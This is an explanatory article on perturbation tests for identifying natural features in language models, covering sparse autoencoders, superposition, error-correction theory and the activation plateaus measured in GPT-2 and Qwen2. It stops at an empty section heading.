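# Perturbation tests for natural features in language models

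## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to be natural

In a perturbation test, researchers change a trained language model's internal state by a small amount, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how much of the change is left at the end. The tests are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field usually describe a model's internal state as a combination of features, such as "this text is in French" or "this line of code contains an error". They have several methods for identifying candidate features, and different methods often produce conflicting candidates. They use perturbation tests to try to find out which candidates correspond to something in the model's own computation.

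### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position, so every position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

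An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space, and one can measure or shift an activation along it.

### Features as directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) think of a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by a direction. They concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They consider three candidates and use the one that defines a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

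Suppose each activation has only two numbers, French text has the direction (1, 0), and computer code has the direction (0, 1). To read a feature off an activation, one projects the activation onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the activation (2, 0.5), the French reading is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and the code reading is 0.5.

If we add a third feature, "this is a question", along (0.6, 0.8), the features overlap, because two dimensions cannot hold three directions at right angles. A French statement with activation (2, 0) then gives a question reading of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even though it isn't a question. Such false readings are called interference, and representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning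 that few are active at once.

The overlap is severe in two dimensions but much milder when there are many. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes an artificial benchmark with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The average overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour was about 0.15, so a feature active at strength 2 would produce a false reading of about 0.3 on that neighbour.

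In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. The most popular tool for proposing them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on a large store of the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

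Here b is a constant vector and each d is a learned direction. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes the SAE to use few directions at a time. This objective does not depend on what later layers do with x. Each unit of the SAE, with its direction, is called a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

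A contrastive direction is simpler to obtain. The analyst picks a concept beforehand, collects two sets of prompts that differ in that concept, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one mean from the other. Harmful and harmless instructions, for example, yield a "refusal direction". Latents and contrastive directions are both only candidate feature directions until a further test shows that the model uses them.

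### Four senses of a "real" feature

Researchers may call a direction a real feature because people can name what the texts with the largest projections onto it have in common. They may also mean that the direction reflects a regularity in the data, that pushing activations along it steers the output in the expected way, or that the model's later computation uses it as a unit. A natural feature is one that is real in the last sense. A direction can be real in any of the other senses without being natural.

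Readability is the easiest property to get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze an SAE's encoder at random values, so each latent responded to a random direction, and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Roughly 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5. People may therefore be able to label a direction that was not learned from the data.

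A direction can also capture real variation in the activations and have no effect on the output. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, gives the example of a small MLP that takes a number x and approximates x² with ten hidden neurons. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, w · a. Adding any vector v at right angles to w leaves the output unchanged, because w · (a + v) = w · a. The activations still vary along such directions as x changes, so a method that uses only the activations can't identify which direction affects the output. The essay calls what such a method finds "features of the activations", as opposed to "features of the model".

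Steering is a stronger test, and Templeton and colleagues relied on it. When they fixed a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They considered results like this compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. But a direction could steer as its label predicts even if no later layer uses it as a unit. In another example from the Apollo essay, activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one per combination, since one active latent is sparser than two. Pushing activations along the "blue square" direction would presumably still make the output more about blue squares, because it raises both blue and square.

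Activation patching is a more controlled intervention. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation, or only its component along some direction, from one run into the other, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to match the source prompt, the copied part seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this inference can fail when the patch is restricted to a direction or a small subspace, because the output can change as intended through a route that the model does not normally use.

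For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (n, u). The first, n, is 2 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use u, but u is 0 on all ordinary text. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a prompt with the concept, (2, 0), into one without it, (0, 0), gives (1, 1). This raises u from 0 to 1 and changes the output, although the concept never acts through u on ordinary text.

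Different directions can also have similar steering effects, so steering does not single out one of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for different kinds of refusal are geometrically distinct, but that adding any of them to a model's activations increased refusal by a similar amount.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretability scores for SAE latents were for some time the main evidence that SAEs find a model's features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what those scores are worth by applying the method to models that have learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of several versions of each:

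- the ordinary trained model;
- a version with every weight redrawn at random, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output) left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

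For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from the texts that activated the latent most. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted the explanation. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits earlier work cited by Heap and colleagues, in which the scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

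One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input vectors are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. A random network can therefore pass on the sparsity of language, and an SAE can find it in the network's activations. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were, and left open which effect dominates.

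Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, whereas latents from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* stresses that the paper's results are not all negative. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may well capture learned computation in trained models, but that a high average score does not show that they do.

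Korznikov and colleagues extended the criticism to trained models. Besides the frozen encoder, they tried SAEs with fixed random decoder directions, and SAEs whose decoder directions could be trained but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this loosely constrained version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. It also did about as well as full training on a patching task, which swaps the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to test whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

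The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because a unit vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction that training chooses. With fully fixed decoder directions, the patching score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Training the directions therefore improves the score, but by less than one would expect if the score depended on finding the model's own features.

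Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which they knew the true features. They packed 3,200 feature directions into 100 dimensions and made some features occur far more often than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design recovered 43%.

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, defends SAEs on different grounds. It argues that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts we already know, but are good for discovering concepts we hadn't thought of. SAEs can be useful in this way whether or not the model computes with their latents, because a latent can still reveal something worth knowing about a body of text.

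### Latents depend on the data

SAE latents appear to depend on the text used to train the SAE as well as on the model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, with identical settings. They used general text for one and conversations with chatbots for the other, and tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each set of latents. A single latent from the conversation-trained SAE did better than 32 latents from the other. The choice of text even mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations run through the base model, before any chat training, rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with general text. The study used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could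 account for part of the gap.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn very different features when only the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features across seeds.

Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE was much more likely to have a latent for a concept that was common in the training text. They found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. On a charitable reading of these results, a model has far more features than any SAE has room for, and each SAE recovers a different sample of the true ones. Ruling that out requires testing what the model does with a direction, not just comparing SAEs with one another.

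### The basic test

The test itself is short. Take an activation x, add a small vector δ along the direction in question, let the remaining layers run, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. The residual stream gives a natural point of reference. Since every block adds its output to the stream, the difference between the two runs at a later layer, at the same token position, is

δ + (the total change in the outputs of the blocks in between).

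If those blocks did not react, δ would arrive intact. For the difference to shrink, they must write something that points against δ.

To judge whether a direction is natural, researchers look for a response that depends on the size of the disturbance along it. Later layers suppress a small disturbance, as they would if they were clearing away interference, and keep or amplify a larger one. Suppression alone does not make a direction natural, because models suppress random disturbances too. A steering experiment with one large push would miss this dependence on size.

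Two measures of the difference recur. The L2 distance between two activations is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If the activations differ by (3, 4), the distance is 5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two runs' probabilities for the next token. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability in the undisturbed run and q is its probability in the disturbed one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If p is 0.5 for each of two tokens and q is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the divergence is about 0.51. The order matters, since swapping p and q gives about 0.37.

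L2 distance and KL divergence can give different results. L2 distance weights all directions equally, including those that don't affect the output. KL divergence measures only the change in the next-token prediction, so it can be near zero even when a perturbation would matter several words later.

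## Why a model that packs many features together should correct errors

The theory of computation in superposition, which means calculating with overlapping features, gives a reason to expect later layers to suppress small disturbances. If a model only stored features in superposition, a few false readings might do little harm. They are a bigger problem when the model also calculates with those features, because each layer takes in the false readings left by the layer before. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can still calculate new features while they share dimensions, provided that it keeps removing the interference.

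### How interference builds up

Hänni and colleagues work with yes/no features. An activation is the sum of the directions of the active features, and at most s of the m features are active at once. To use a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with a read-off vector. The result must always be within a small error ε of 1 if the feature is active, and within ε of 0 if it isn't. If they only required some threshold to separate "on" from "off", the gap between the two could be arbitrarily narrow, and there may then be no MLP layer that makes even the AND of two features readable.

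Interference makes these readings inexact. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. The reading for an inactive feature includes one such overlap from each of the s active features. Because their signs vary, these overlaps partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(s/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for random Gaussian directions, which has a standard deviation of √(s/d).

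Now suppose a layer has to compute ANDs. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only if both x and y are 1. With one neuron for each pair of features, the layer would need about m²/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. To read off the AND of a pair, one averages over the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, which adds to the error already in the inputs. Over many layers, the total error can grow exponentially. For example, if each layer tripled the error, an error of 0.02 would exceed 0.5 after three layers.

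A linear operation can't solve this, because shrinking a false reading of 0.1 to 0.01 would also shrink a true reading of 1 to 0.1. The network needs an operation that removes small readings and leaves large ones unchanged, like the noise gate that sound engineers use to mute a channel until the signal passes a threshold. Hänni and colleagues write such a gate as a function that returns x if |x| is greater than ε, and 0 otherwise.

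### Cleaning more features than there are neurons

The obvious design would give every feature its own gate, but then the layer would need as many neurons as features. The main construction of Hänni and colleagues is an error-correction layer in which features share gates:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign (+1 or −1) for each neuron in the set.
2. The layer reads every feature and adds the reading, with the matching sign, to each neuron in that feature's set.
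3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from a few ReLUs.

The rounding is correct as long as the errors in a neuron's total add up to less than 1/3. The result is a new encoding of the same features, with interference back down to about √(s/d).

Each neuron serves about m/√(sd) features. Their errors have random signs, so they add up to about ε times the square root of that number. If we ignore s and logarithmic factors, this total stays small enough only if ε is below about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2). But ε is at least about 1/√d, the typical overlap between two directions, so the layer can handle at most about d^(3/2) features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also traces this scale to the correction layer's tolerance for error.

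The network in the main theorem alternates AND layers with correction layers, so half of its layers only correct errors. It can emulate any logical circuit that is m gates wide and L layers deep, as long as L grows no faster than a power of m. The network needs a width of about m^(2/3)s² (again up to logarithmic factors) and a depth of 2L. It gives correct results on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most s features active in every layer.

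This is a proof that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The proof covers plain stacks of MLP layers, without attention or a residual stream, and language models might not rely on superposition at all. Hänni and colleagues also concede that their whole perspective could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

There are small examples of this. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a network trained to compute 100 features with 50 neurons. With the usual squared-error loss, the network learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, which requires sharing neurons between features. A baseline that didn't share neurons had about 26 times the loss. *A tale of three theories*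 (Vaintrob, 2026) studies a two-layer network whose only task is to denoise sparse inputs.

### A worked example

A residual stream with 4,000 dimensions might hold 100,000 features in random directions, of which 30 are active at strength 1. The reading on an inactive feature then has a standard deviation of √(30/4,000) ≈ 0.087. If every feature has a gate at 0.5, an inactive feature passes only when its interference exceeds 5.8 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion. Across all 100,000 features, a false pass occurs on only about one activation in 2,500. The readings of the active features scatter around 1 by a similar amount, so they almost always pass.

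With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is √(30/1,000) ≈ 0.173, and the gate is only 2.9 standard deviations from zero. The probability of a false pass rises to about 0.002. Roughly 200 inactive features then pass the gate, compared with 30 active ones.

Computing with the readings is harder than sorting them into "on" and "off". Suppose the 4,000-dimensional model computes the AND of every pair without gating first, by adding the two readings and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. For the 3 million pairs with exactly one active member, the sums scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so about 70 of these pairs would pass falsely. Only 435 pairs have both members active. If the model gates the individual readings first, these false ANDs almost disappear.

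Li and colleagues find that errors in this task come in bursts, because one feature with an unusually high reading enters many pairs at once. When only a tiny fraction of the features are active, the number of dimensions needed is about s ln m times a constant between 2 and 16. The constant depends on the threshold and on how strictly one rules out errors.

The example gives each feature its own gate, so the model would need 100,000 gates. The shared gates of Hänni and colleagues would not work at this size. About 290 features would share each neuron, and their errors would add up to about 1.5, above the tolerance of 1/3. Although 100,000 is below the theorem's bound of 4,000^(3/2) ≈ 253,000, that bound ignores constants and logarithmic factors and applies only to sufficiently large networks. The example therefore illustrates how gating affects interference, but does not explain how a real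 model could fit in so many gates.

### What the theory predicts for a perturbation

Suppose a researcher pushes the activation along the direction of one inactive feature. A push of length L raises that feature's reading by L, so the reading reaches the gate when L = 0.5. This push is small compared with the activation, which has a length of about √30 ≈ 5.5.

A push of length L in a random direction changes each feature's reading by a random amount with a standard deviation of L/√4,000, or about L/63. The largest of 100,000 such changes is typically a little over 4 standard deviations. If we ignore existing interference, the push must be a little over 7 long before any feature reaches 0.5, which is about 14 times the length needed along a single feature. Including the interference reduces the required length to about 5, because some inactive features are already partway to the threshold.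 In both cases, the random push must be roughly as long as the activation itself.

A push along an equal mixture of two features falls in between. It raises each feature's reading by L/√2, so it reaches the gate at a length of about 0.71. The table below shows how a gate at 0.5 affects different pushes in the 4,000-dimensional example, again ignoring existing interference.

| Length of push | Along one inactive feature | Equal mixture of two inactive features | Random direction |
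|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reading 0.30: removed | Readings 0.21: removed | Largest reading about 0.02: removed |
| 0.6 | Reading 0.60: passes | Readings 0.42: removed | Largest reading about 0.04: removed |
| 2 | Reading 2.0: passes | Readings 1.4: both pass | Largest reading about 0.13: removed |
| 8 | Reading 8.0: passes | Readings 5.7: both pass | Largest reading about 0.54: false features begin to pass |

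Later layers should therefore suppress small disturbances in every direction, but as a disturbance grows, the suppression should fail much sooner along feature directions than along others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) likewise argue in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that error correction must treat feature directions differently from other directions.

Gates differ in how they treat readings above the threshold. A plain noise gate passes a reading of 0.6 unchanged, but the staircase function of Hänni and colleagues, which rises from 0 to 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, amplifies it to 0.8.

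The table also shows that repair alone can't identify a direction as a feature, because a push of length 2 disappears completely in a random direction but survives along a feature. Repair doesn't rule out a feature either, since the push of 0.3 along a feature disappears too, and the staircase function would restore an active feature after a push that lowered its reading from 1 to 0.8. Telling the directions apart requires finding the push size at which repair stops and comparing it across directions.

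### Is error correction evidence of work?

Another, more ambitious argument starts from the resources that error correction requires. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for a broad class of tasks including pairwise ANDs, a network that computes m features in superposition needs at least on the order of m log m bits in its weights. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Equivalently, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

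They also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m log m neurons. It too spreads features over random sets of neurons, then applies a threshold that sets values below 1/2 to 0 and returns values near 1 to 1. It needs fewer neurons than the m^(2/3) of Hänni and colleagues and makes no errors. But the proof assumes a small, fixed number of active features, and extending it to v active features multiplies the network's size by about v2^v log m. For 30 active features, this factor is in the hundreds of billions.

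Storing features takes a far smaller network than computing with them. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so m features may need only on the order of log m dimensions. Computing takes more because the weights have to specify which function the network computes. Even if a network only rearranges its features, there are m! ways to order m outputs, and the network needs different weights for each. Specifying one order takes about m log₂ m bits. The same lower bound holds for ANDs, so their difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

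A similar counting argument applies to denoising. Suppose a layer's weights can be set to denoise any subset of N directions and erase the others. There are 2^N subsets, and each needs its own setting of the weights. Weights that hold B bits have only 2^B settings, so N can't be larger than B. A denoised direction therefore uses at least one bit on average. On this argument, a model that denoises a direction uses part of its limited capacity to protect it, which is evidence that the direction matters to the computation.

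The counting is correct, but it assumes that the directions are independent, so that the layer could denoise any one of them without the others. A single rule can denoise many directions at once. For example, a layer could set every activation shorter than some fixed length to zero and leave longer ones unchanged. In every direction, this layer would suppress small pushes away from zero and keep large ones, and its only parameter would be the length. Such a rule needs little specific information in the weights, since Hänni and colleagues show that a layer with random weights can estimate an activation's length. Neighbouring directions aren't independent either, because a layer that denoises one direction will also largely denoise its neighbours.

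The lower bound of Adler and Shavit holds even when only two features are active, but their nearly matching construction relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Without sparsity, there is no guarantee that a layer close to the minimum size can denoise directions.

Even under both assumptions, the bound doesn't apply to individual directions. Adler and Shavit stress that their theorem holds for almost all functions in a class but may not hold for a particular one, which could have a short description. A trained language model is a single function, but they apply the bound to the range of functions that an architecture could learn through training.

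The minimum number of bits needed to protect directions is also small. An MLP block with 4,000 dimensions and 16,000 hidden neurons has 128 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. At log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits each, 100,000 directions would need 1.7 million bits, less than 0.1% of the total. The actual number may be much higher, but this minimum gives no reason to think that a model has only enough capacity to protect its important directions.

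A network can also compute things it wasn't trained to compute. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of features readable. The weights need to store information only when a network treats some directions differently from others that it could have treated the same way. So if suppression stops much sooner along one direction than along comparable ones, and no general rule such as the length rule explains it, the weights probably contain something specific to that direction. We can't tell from the counting argument whether that direction is a feature or a side effect of training.

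## How small perturbations are run, and the flat response they reveal

Researchers push the same activation by many different amounts and plot the resulting change near the end of the model against the size of the push. This tests whether later layers suppress small pushes but not large ones.

### The procedure

Most experiments follow these steps:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the residual stream at an early layer, usually at the last token. This vector is the base activation, x.
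2. Choose a direction d. It can be random, a candidate feature direction, or the direction from x towards the activation of another text.
3. Move x some distance along d and put the result in its place.
4. Run the remaining layers.
5. Compare this run with the undisturbed one, using the L2 distance between their activations at a late layer or the KL divergence between their next-token predictions.
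6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for dozens of sizes, then for other texts and directions.

A change at the last token leaves all other positions unchanged, because attention only brings in information from earlier positions. The whole response therefore comes from one altered vector. The change is made at an early layer so that many later layers can act on it. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb layer 2 and measure the response at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer tends to behave atypically. They use 30 base activations, each from five tokens of web text, and take the median response at each perturbation size.

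Averaging over texts in this way can hide the shape of the individual curves. If the response jumps at a different perturbation size for each text, the average rises gradually even though no single curve does. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, averaged over about 2 million tokens and acknowledged this weakness.

Researchers reduce a curve to one number by setting a threshold and noting the perturbation size at which the response first passes it. When they measure size as an angle, this number is the plateau-breaking angle.

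### Adding a vector or rotating the activation

There are two ways to move x. The simpler one is to add a vector:

x′ = x + αd

Here d has length 1 and α is the length of the push. Adding usually changes both the direction and the length of the activation. The other way is to rotate x towards d while keeping its length fixed. The researcher removes from d whatever component it has along x, rescales the rest to length 1, and calls the result u. The rotated activation is

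x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. At 0° this is x itself, at 90° it is a vector of the same length along u, and at 180° it is −x.

For example, let x = (2, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d once gives (2.6, 0.8), which is 36% longer than x and points 17° away from it. Rotating x by 17° toward u = (0, 1) gives (1.91, 0.58), which still has length 2.

The length matters because of normalisation. In most transformers, each block rescales its input to a standard length, so its output depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length. The residual stream isn't rescaled, so a longer activation receives nearly the same additions as a shorter one with the same direction, but they change its direction less. Two perturbations could therefore produce different responses just because they lengthen x by different amounts. Rotating x avoids this because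 it keeps the length fixed.

Very long pushes along a straight line are uninformative because they arrive intact whatever the direction d. As α grows, the activation points more and more along d, so the blocks' outputs settle to a constant vector c and the stream ends up at x′ + c. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found straight-line tests difficult for this reason and instead used the rotation formula to move activations around a full circle.

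Changes in angle and length can also do different kinds of damage. In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changes in angle harmed next-word prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length, but changes in length did more harm on a test of subject–verb agreement. Other model families behaved differently, so a result from adding vectors may not carry over to rotation.

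Rotation also weakens the original activation, multiplying it by cos θ. At 10° the original keeps 98% of its strength, but at 40° it keeps only 77%. A rotation of 40° therefore tests the model's response to a weaker original signal as well as to an added one. The weakening is the same for every direction at a given angle, so it doesn't bias comparisons between directions. The choice of method doesn't seem to change the results of those comparisons. Both *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* and an earlier report on the same project, *Finding features in transformers* (2026), repeated their rotation experiments with added vectors and reached the same conclusions.

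### When is a response flat?

A flat start to a curve can be misleading, especially when the curve shows KL divergence. For a small enough push, any smooth function responds in proportion, so doubling the push doubles the L2 distance downstream, but KL divergence grows with the square of the push. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Shifting the first to 0.51 gives a divergence of about 0.0002. Shifting it to 0.6, ten times as far, gives about 0.02, a hundred times as much.

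A KL curve therefore starts flat in any smooth model, even one that does not suppress perturbations. Evidence of suppression must come from the length of the flat stretch, or from a comparison with activations where we would not expect one. L2 distance is a useful check because it should rise in a roughly straight line without suppression, and slowly then more steeply with it. Lee and Heimersheim found a linear L2 response to small perturbations in GPT-2 small. "Flat" in this literature thus means that the response is small compared with what follows, and rarely that it is zero.

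### The first results in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) set out to test the prediction of error correction that Mendel had helped derive with Hänni and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 small on 10-token sequences of web text and perturbed the last token's activation just before the second block. They measured the KL divergence of the predictions and the L2 distance at the end of the model.

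Heimersheim and Mendel mainly compared real base activations, taken from text, with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The 768 entries of a random activation therefore had the same averages as real ones and varied together in the same way, but the vector as a whole corresponded to no text. They rotated both kinds in random directions. The KL divergence barely changed around real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but rose immediately around random ones. Pushing the activations in a straight line gave the same contrast.

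Heimersheim and Mendel called the flat stretch around a real activation a plateau. It is surprisingly wide. A rotation of 40° moves the activation by 0.68 times its own length. This is roughly what we would expect from the worked example with 4,000 dimensions, in which a random push had to be about as long as the activation before it opened any gates. The two agree only loosely, because the number of features in that example was made up and Heimersheim and Mendel didn't use uniformly random directions. They moved activations towards random vectors with the covariance of real activations. Uniformly random directions had much less effect.

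Heimersheim and Mendel attributed the plateau to the removal of interference, assuming that a real activation contains about 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. They also reported that pushes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than random pushes, but Lee and Heimersheim later showed that this comparison was flawed.

Heimersheim and Mendel themselves raised a less interesting possible explanation for the contrast between real and random activations: "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Training directly shapes a model's response only to activations that occur on text, so a rapid change around a vector that never occurs doesn't require a special theory.

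Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, again found plateaus around real activations but not around artificial ones. Finlayson and colleagues, however, tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that random activations with realistic covariance, like real ones, lie in regions where a few layers compress nearby points. They did find that the path between two real activations crossed a zone where small steps had large effects, while the path between two random ones usually did not. The lack of a plateau around random activations in GPT-2 small may therefore not hold generally.

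The plateaus around real activations have held up better. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports them in models from six families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Stable regions between prompts

If every real activation has a plateau around it, then something has to happen on the way from one activation to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied these paths. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with a blend of the two:

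A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values

They then measured the L2 distance between the final activation of this run and that of the undisturbed run on the first prompt. Dividing each distance by the distance at α = 1 gives a curve that always ends at 1. A straight line means the output changes at a steady rate along the path.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave a curve that was flat, jumped sharply and then flattened again. The model's preference between the two most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", switched in much the same way. For pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space is divided into stable regions. The output changes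 little inside a region and a lot at its boundary, and similar prompts share a region.

To see whether this holds more widely, they took 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books and ran them through Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. OLMo is a family of open models for which checkpoints from different stages of training are available. Three results stand out:

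- In untrained models, the median curve was close to a straight line.
- The jump became sharper as training went on, and this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the one with 7 billion.
- The jump was also sharper in larger models.

The steeper median curve could mean that boundaries become sharper or that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them. Janiak and colleagues examined flat slices through the activations of three prompts and coloured each point by how closely its output matched those of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. By the end of training, after 2,750 billion tokens, they formed solid patches with narrow borders. In some slices, regions also appeared to split during training. A comment in the forum discussion of *Characterizing stable regions* suggests that both happen, with error correction making each region more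 stable while the model learns finer distinctions and splits regions up. The workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), also mentions error correction only as a possibility.

A straight curve is hard to interpret on its own. Janiak and colleagues take it as a sign that two similar prompts lie in the same region, but untrained models also give nearly straight curves, because they have no regions. Every curve ends at 1, so its shape doesn't show how much the output changed in total. A small total change would suggest a shared region, while a large one would suggest that the model responds at a steady rate.

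The link with meaning is also weaker than the examples suggest. When Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs by the steepest slope of their curves (a straight line has a slope of 1), those below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while those above 10 had different ones. One low-slope pair, "And when the" and "how much I am in the", has little in common apart from the last word. After a single layer, the activation may still mostly represent the current token, so many apparent semantic boundaries could be boundaries between tokens. Token differences don't explain everything, since "mist" and "dust" are different tokens too, but Janiak and colleagues chose only three such pairs, by hand.

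#### Regions and polytopes

A stable region might be a single linear piece of the network. A network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. The set of inputs with a given pattern of active neurons is called a polytope, and a deep network has an enormous number of them. Qwen2 has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, so its pieces are not exactly linear, but one can still count how many gates change sign.

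Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had switched between the start and end of each path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had switched, although the output curve showed only one jump. The count is a low estimate of the boundaries crossed, because it ignores the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and switched back. A stable region must therefore contain many polytopes. Neurons switch even on a plateau, but the switches have little combined effect on the output. The comparison between regions and polytopes is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't measure the size of a region or count the regions.

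#### How far the result extends

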